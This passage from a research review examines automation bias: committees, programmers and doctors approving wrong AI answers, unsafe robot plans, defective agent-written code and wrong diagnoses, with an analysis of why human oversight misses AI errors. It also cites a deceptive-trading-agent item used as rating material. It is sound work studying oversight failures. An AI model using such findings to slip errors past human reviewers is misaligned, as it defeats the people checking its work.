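- **Candidate answers.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- **Subtasks.** Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with subtasks. Across all questions, help made little difference to accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks.

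The next table converts the published percentages into right answers per 1,000 questions.

| Committee answers that were right | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| Candidate answers: 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| Candidate answers: all 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| Subtasks: 366 questions Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
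| Subtasks: 634 questions Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| Subtasks: all 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With subtasks, committees gained 72 correct answers where Gemini was right and lost 52 where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy rose. For someone overseeing Gemini, the gains matter much less than the losses. If Gemini's answer stands unless a person objects, a committee changes nothing by agreeing with a correct answer, but it lets an error through when it no longer notices a wrong one.

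These catch rates are approximate because Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own, which does not always match whether the help a rater saw pointed to the wrong answer. A rater given candidate answers might have seen the right one in the list.

When the answer that Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom chose the right one. Among raters who picked something from the list, 11% chose the right answer on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Picking at random from a list of three would give 33%. Raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not following it. They may have found the reasons for the wrong answer more persuasive, or the questions may have misled people and Sonnet in the same way.

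### Unsafe plans that raters approved

The results on unsafe plans are the most relevant to oversight. Raters read detailed plans for a household robot and judged whether it should carry them out or refuse. When the plan was unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans. As in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with AI help seem to have been more willing to approve.

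Shi and colleagues warn that all of their comparisons between helped and unhelped raters are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. This matters for the robot plans, for example, because only 11 people judged them without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks. With three ratings for each of 640 plans, each unhelped rater judged about 175 plans on average, while each rater with subtasks judged about 45. The unhelped raters may have missed fewer unsafe plans because they were unusually careful or had more practice.

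The researchers also found that, on the questions about different cultures, their software had discarded 26% of the ratings people made without help because of how they had typed their answers, but almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. When the researchers corrected this, most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions disappeared.

Irons and colleagues did assign people at random, and they also found that errors got through while overall accuracy barely changed, which makes the overall result easier to believe. Their experiment was much smaller and used simpler material, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

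### Confident mistakes and doubtful ones

Shi and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each answer, on a five-point scale that the paper converts to percentages. They report that raters with subtasks were more confident than raters without help, but give no averages. They also combined people and AI by keeping the AI's answer unless the rater was more confident than the AI. Because raters with subtasks were more confident, this rule chose their answers more often than those of raters without help. The combination was also 0.5 points less accurate with subtasks than without help, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no real difference.

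Individual cases show that people can follow wrong advice with or without confidence. In one, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider's tip when deciding to buy shares. The correct verdict was "not deceptive", because the message mentioned the tip. Three raters without help got this right, at 75%, 75% and 50% confidence. Three raters with candidate answers all got it wrong, at 50%, 25% and 50%. Their errors show automation bias without overconfidence, since they were less sure on average than the unhelped raters. Rechecking their least confident verdicts would probably have caught the mistake.

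In a contrasting case, raters had to choose which of two replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. Three raters without help chose the right one, all at 50% confidence. Three raters with subtasks chose the wrong one, at 75%, 50% and 100% confidence, so rechecking the least confident verdicts would be less likely to find this mistake. But the raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so the AI's choice may have been reasonable given what they were shown. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate how help can mislead people, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is.

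### Why these results say little about elicitation skill

Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues varied participants' skill at prompting or compared good prompters with poor ones. Participants also had almost no chance to use that skill. In the film experiments, the question that went to the AI was already written, and in most of them everyone who asked got one of the same three stored answers. In the safety experiments, the rating platform handled the prompting.

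The results show that AI answers can make people with no special skill more confident and less likely to correct errors, so overconfidence among skilled users does not necessarily come from their skill.

Skill could still make the problem better or worse, depending on what people use it to ask for. Asking a chatbot to expand on its answer would produce something like the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. People who instead ask for the relevant passages from the source, and check that they are genuine, would get something closer to the matching paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

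## Programmers who approved defective code from an AI agent

Participants in the film and safety experiments had almost no use for prompting skill. In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues published an experiment in which 36 people worked directly with a coding agent and reported their experience with such tools. It comes closer to testing the whole claim than the earlier ones, because participants reviewed both correct code and code with known defects, and rated their confidence after every task.

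### Six tasks, two with a silent defect

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. In each of six tasks, they asked the agent to write one function, a short piece of code that does a single job. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run automated checks. The code had to pass these checks before participants could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

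The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would first produce. On two tasks, the code was correct. On two others, it had a defect that the automated checks did not detect. On the last two, it had an obvious defect that made it fail the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Good prompting therefore could not prevent a defect, though it could help someone find or fix one.

In the billing task, the code had to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The faulty version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them. These invented amounts show which tests would reveal the mistake:

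| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Someone who ran only the first two tests would see the right total both times and learn nothing about refunds. Of the 12 people who received this defect, nine found and fixed it. On the hardest task, only one of 12 found and fixed the defect. The code was supposed to merge only overlapping classes in a room's timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes.

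Overall, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, a catch rate of 39%.

### Python proficiency and experience with agents

People who rated their Python higher caught more silent defects:

| Self-rated Python proficiency | People | Silent defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

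Proficiency correlated with catching defects (0.34, *p* = 0.041), which at face value means that domain knowledge helped people catch errors. Experience with agentic tools showed no reliable relationship with catching them (*p* > 0.48). Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were no more thorough or effective than people who did so less often.

The study is too small to support that contrast firmly. Each person reviewed only two silent defects, so the beginners caught about two of 12 and the advanced programmers about eight of 14. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.60. For tool experience, a *p*-value of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, positive or negative. If it was positive, the interval would be about −0.22 to 0.43. Experience with agents might therefore do slight harm, have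 no effect, or help as much as knowing Python.

Both measures were also self-reported, and frequent use of agents doesn't imply skill, since someone may delegate work to them every day and still write poor prompts.

A larger experiment raises doubts about the Python result too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. The researchers found no evidence that Python expertise, programming experience or use of language models predicted accuracy.

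This agrees with Dissanayake and colleagues' result on tool experience but not on Python. The tasks may explain the difference on Python. Judging one line of code mostly takes careful logic, whereas finding and repairing a fault in a working function also takes the ability to write and run tests. But the correlation with Python proficiency only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so it may be due to chance.

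### Confidence in code that was wrong

After each task, the participants in the agent experiment rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first three tasks, mean confidence was 4.30 when they had caught the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the last three tasks, the means were 4.22 and 3.94.

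Some of this confidence was reasonable, because four of the six tasks had no silent defect. If participants handed in correct code on all four, about 80% of their solutions were right, so someone who felt fairly sure every time may have been close to calibrated overall. We can't calculate overconfidence exactly because the ratings were not probabilities. But participants felt almost as sure of the defective solutions as of the repaired ones, so their confidence had low sensitivity to defects.

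Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. This gives a *d*′ of about 0.6, so they could tell the two apart only a little better than by guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their judgements were right or wrong.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain language. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, mean confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with none. The drop in accuracy was statistically reliable only when compared with complete comments, but there was no sign that the extra confidence was justified. Long explanations had a similar effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, where most participants lacked domain knowledge.

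Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. In the agent experiment, the mean thoroughness rating was 4.14 out of 5 for silent defects that people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the code.

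Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether skill with AI inflates confidence, because they did not compare people with more and less experience of agentic tools. They do observe that participants with less programming experience were not correspondingly less confident. This suggests that the weakest programmers had the largest gap between confidence and ability, which is a problem of too little domain knowledge rather than too much skill with AI.

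### Generic and diagnostic checks

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. The researchers coded participants' messages to the agent and the tests they ran, then traced what happened to each of the 71 silent defects:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
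| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Caught the defect through a targeted check | 26 |
| Caught the defect in another way | 2 |

A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work, does not test for any particular error. A diagnostic check gives a different result depending on whether the defect is present. In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge was relevant to the requirements but not diagnostic, because the faulty code handled cancellations correctly.

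One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, or unusual inputs that code often gets wrong. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, as the requirements said it should. That participant tried an input with mixed capitals, and the code failed. Both participants were active, but only the second had worked out what the existing checks left untested.

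Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that exposed it, and fixed it in 26. Most of the failures came earlier, when participants chose what to test. Skill with an agent might help here, because a good prompter can ask for a test of a specific requirement. But the person still has to think of the requirement the code might not meet, or recognise whether the agent's own list of tests covers it.

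Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud and found that suspicion led to better tests. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged an assertion wrong, the programmer worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, the programmer already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. A reviewer who finds the code plausible may never construct the example that would show it is wrong. In the main experiment, 92% of programmers recognised that an assertion about the items two lists share was correct, but only 10% recognised that another assertion about the same function was wrong. The wrong assertion failed only when a shared item appeared more than once in the first list.

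Surveys suggest generic checks are also common outside the laboratory. Over half of the research programmers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) said they ran the generated code to evaluate it. Only a quarter of respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line first. Running code tests it only on the inputs the person chooses.

### What changed after feedback and visible failures

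After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their catch rate on silent defects then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their mean confidence on those tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that confidence had become better calibrated. But if the catch rate nearly doubled while confidence barely changed, the gap between them must have narrowed.

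The programmers went beyond the automated checks about as often before the feedback as after it, on about 92% of the silent-defect tasks. After the feedback, their checks produced evidence of the defect more often (57%, up from 42%). They also interpreted that evidence better, recognising the defect in 19 of 20 such cases, compared with 11 of 15 before.

The experiment had no group that continued without seeing any results, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant, who had felt good about all three tasks but failed one, also came to think that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. People reviewing an agent's work in an ordinary job rarely get a full list of the defects they missed, so they have less reason to become suspicious.

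A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may have restored participants' trust in the agent.

Fading alertness doesn't fully explain these figures. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the obvious one. If the effect of the obvious failure had merely worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, only six people had a correct task between the obvious defect and the silent one, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

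### Insecure code that people believed was secure

Before agents were common, researchers had found a gap between confidence and code quality. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, and 14 to work without AI.

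People with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without it on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed. On a database task, 36% of people with the assistant left the code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in ordinary input, compared with 7% of people without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. However, when the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference in actual security fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056).

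People who put more work into their prompts, for example by supplying helper functions or adjusting the assistant's settings, were more likely to end up with secure code, which is evidence against the idea that skilled users do worse. On the encryption task, 20% of answers from people who adjusted the temperature setting were insecure, compared with 70% from people who didn't. Changing the setting may have improved the code, or the people who changed it may have been more careful or more comfortable with programming tools.

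This is some of the most direct evidence on elicitation skill, because Perry and colleagues recorded what participants typed instead of asking them how skilled they were. But it doesn't show whether the better prompters received safer code or were better at spotting unsafe code. Both probably mattered, since 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. Not every kind of effort helped. Participants often accepted code after using the assistant's previous output as their next prompt, but this was much less common among those whose answers were secure.

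A newer experiment found the same misplaced belief but not the same harm. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The tasks used security APIs, which are ready-made tools for things such as connecting a program safely to a server. Copilot helped developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security.

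All the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. Mousavi and colleagues also list earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%, and in another, Copilot improved security on a more complex problem. Whether AI makes code less secure therefore seems to depend on the tool and the task.

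### Misjudged speed and missed errors

People can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them. This is a different mistake from approving faulty code, and a developer can make either one without the other.

The best-known evidence on speed comes from a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

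The developers could tell longer tasks from shorter ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task took with AI and without it.

Experience with the main tool, an AI code editor called Cursor, did not seem to help. The slowdown was similar for developers who had used it before, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. With 16 developers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. There was also no sign that developers let more errors through when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the code they submitted was of similar quality with and without AI.

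The slowdown has probably not lasted. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no change. The true gains may be larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, but thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

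If the estimate for the returning developers is right, their old belief in a 20% saving would now be nearly correct. The tools would have improved without the developers becoming better judges of their own speed. Knowing about the earlier mistake may make people more cautious. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the 2025 result in mind.

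Experiments on much simpler tasks show the same illusion in the general public. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short passage. One compared the times that people predicted with the times that others actually took:

| Mean time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
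| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times well but expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was. On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. Writing the prompt took more time than reading and using the reply, and people may have overlooked this when they imagined the task. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same mismatch among 1,237 people, but not when they imagined getting help from another person.

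In their last experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether using AI corrects the illusion. They randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. People who had used AI chose it again on 44.5% of the tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it on 27.7%. People who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though it was.

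Unlike the programming studies, this experiment assigned experience with AI at random, so it shows that brief use can make people's beliefs about AI less accurate than working alone does. Part of the difference may be because the people who worked alone had just seen how quickly they could do such tasks. Two short tasks also build very little skill, and the experiment did not test whether people could catch the AI's mistakes.

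## Doctors given wrong AI advice

In the agent experiment, programmers who rated their Python skills higher caught more defects, but the larger experiment on assertions showed no benefit from expertise. Doctors are a stronger test of whether domain knowledge protects people from an AI's mistakes, because they train for years to make the judgements the AI advises on. In one trial, the doctors had also taken a course on using AI.

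### Radiologists who followed wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the researchers had simulated this product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

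| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

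Experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just less willing to follow suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 20.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, and a correct one 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. They would have got similar results by departing from one suggestion in five at random. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 17.7% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists may have noticed more errors than the 19.8% reflects, since someone who rejects a wrong category can still choose another wrong one.

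A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook this advantage. On the 40 mammograms, very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%. If the AI had been wrong only 2% of the time and the rates in the table had stayed the same, those figures would have been 82% and 79%, even though the experienced group would still have caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors.

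According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with how radiologists performed without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread anyway. The belief that the advice came from an AI may not have mattered much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

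According to a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make these decisions. A later mammography study, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, recorded where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those mammograms less, which limits how much their skill at recognising tumours can help.

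Most other research also finds that experience helps. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. But Roy and colleagues cite an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. The best readers already made the most correct judgements without the software, so they had the most to lose by following it. Strong domain knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will lose less by following an AI.

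### Doctors who had taken an AI course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had both medical knowledge and AI training. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

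The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional references. The researchers randomly gave half of the doctors the model's unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

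Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
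| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurt doctors' scores. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top-diagnosis scores came entirely from the other three cases, where it would be about 29 points. Some of the doctors hadn't consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

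Training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped, made no difference or did harm. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some doctors in each group wrong advice. A 14-point drop in trained doctors' reasoning scores would mean that the course had protected them if untrained doctors' scores fell by 25 points, but that it had done harm if untrained doctors' scores fell by only 8.

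The trial doesn't show that training inflates confidence either, because both of its registered outcomes were diagnostic scores. It also provides little evidence about prompting skill. The course taught prompting, but the researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so doctors had little opportunity to get better answers by improving their prompts.

### When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer

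Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI made on its own. They built CORA, a system that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. The version that doctors saw ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

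The 46 doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that doctors would judge the text and not the textbook's reputation.

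Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with CORA's help than without it. The published counts also allow a separate calculation for the questions that CORA got wrong:

| Right answers from doctors | Alone | After seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All 736 decisions | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

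The doctors gained far more from CORA's right answers than they lost to its wrong ones, so it was useful to them as an adviser. But they oversaw it badly, correcting 31 wrong answers while replacing or rejecting 67 right ones. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and giving the doctors the final say lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

Chanda and colleagues separate useful from harmful reliance with two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had introduced. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the doctor was at first wrong and the AI was right:

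relative AI reliance = times the doctor adopted the AI's answer / times the doctor was wrong and the AI right.

Relative self-reliance covers the opposite cases:

relative self-reliance = times the doctor kept the right answer / times the doctor was right and the AI wrong.

The doctors scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on the first measure and 64.6% (31 of 48) on the second. A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would score 100% on both. One who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, so the doctors did not simply defer to it.

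Both measures depended heavily on whether a doctor thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

When doctors thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer almost as often when it was wrong (65% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Chanda and colleagues suggest that the cited passages often covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

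Trusting the citations was still reasonable on average. When a doctor found a passage supportive, and either the doctor or CORA was right but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Even when no passage seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such cases (67%). Doctors would therefore have got the most answers right by switching to CORA's answer every time. They gave up 15 right answers after accepting a citation. To avoid this without losing the benefit of CORA's correct advice, they would have needed a way to recognise which supportive-looking passages didn't prove CORA's answer right.

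These results don't show that a supportive citation caused doctors to switch, because the doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for keeping a right answer despite a supportive citation is 17% to 53%.

The doctors' increase in accuracy may not all be due to CORA, because the study had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA. Reconsidering can also do harm. Doctors changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, including six where CORA had agreed with the right answer.

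Chanda and colleagues report similar gains in accuracy at every level of experience. They report no confidence ratings, so the study shows when doctors deferred to the AI but not how sure they felt afterwards.

### Pathologists using AI to examine tissue

Two studies of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, reported much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

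Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. They recorded automation bias when someone was right alone but wrong with the AI, which had made the same mistake. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

That figure is not comparable with the error rates in the mammography experiment, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right. If the AI had put one image in five on the wrong side of the line, for example, it would have been wrong in 112 assessments, and 38 is 34% of 112. Some of the 38 may also have been due to chance. An expert who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no group in the study repeated the task without AI advice.

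The AI's advice brought doctors' estimates closer to the truth on average, by about two percentage points without time pressure and about three with it. But it made the decision that depends on those estimates slightly worse. It corrected 29 mistakes about which side of the 25% line an estimate should fall on, and introduced 38.

Participants worked on half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, participants' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

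The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI for diagnosing lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without the AI, with the two readings in randomised order and at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4.

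Across 5,264 observations, the AI helped pathologists correct 477 wrong diagnoses. In 12 observations (0.2%), they first diagnosed the case correctly on their own, then adopted the AI's error. On this evidence the AI did far more good than harm, but it was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. When it was wrong, their final diagnosis matched its error in 93 observations (77.5%) and was correct in only 26 (21.7%).

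The pathologists had also gotten 81 of those 93 diagnoses wrong without the AI, so most were not right answers that the AI's advice had changed to wrong ones. Still, a hospital that relied on these pathologists to catch the AI's mistakes would have caught only about a fifth of them.

#### Confidence in the pathology studies

In both pathology studies, confidence was higher with AI. In the tumour-cell study, it rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5. Everyone worked without AI first, so part of the rise may have come from repeating the task.

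People who felt surer of their AI-assisted estimates had moved closer to the AI's figure, but those who had felt surer when working alone relied on it slightly less. The study can't show whether confidence made people follow the AI or following it made them confident.

Participants with more professional experience also relied less on the AI. Average reliance was 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). In the statistical model, reliance was about 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five, but only two participants had less than five. The measure covers good advice as well as bad, so lower reliance shows more independence but not necessarily a better ability to catch errors.

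In the lung study, pathologists' confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 while their accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points, so they had good reason to feel surer on average. These averages don't show how sure they were about the 93 diagnoses that matched the AI's errors. Clinicians' confidence is often a poor guide to their mistakes even without AI, so we can't assume they doubted those diagnoses.

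### Why the studies found such different rates of harm

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they counted. The share of all cases in which AI advice makes a doctor give up a right answer is

harm rate = *e* × *r* × *g*.

Here *e* is how often the AI is wrong, *r* is how often doctors would be right alone in those cases, and *g* is how often they then give up the right answer. A low harm rate may mean that doctors resist wrong advice well, or only that they rarely receive it.

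| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Errors planted? | Right answers given up, of all cases | Right answers given up, when only the doctor was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, trained doctors | 50% | Yes | – | – |
| Mammograms | 30% | Yes | – | – |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | No | 2.3% | 35% |
| Tumour-cell estimates | Large errors on about half | No | 6.8% | – |
| Lung tissue | 2.3% | No | 0.2% | At least 31% |

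The last figure for lung tissue is a minimum because pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 observations in which the AI was wrong, and they abandoned 12 of those correct diagnoses. The rate of harm was about ten times higher in the dermatology study than in the lung study, but doctors in the two studies may have been about equally willing to abandon a correct answer. The main difference is that the dermatology AI was wrong more than five times as often.

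In the lung study, one in ten of the AI's errors led a pathologist to give up a correct diagnosis. If that proportion held, an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would cause this harm in 3% of cases, not 0.2%.

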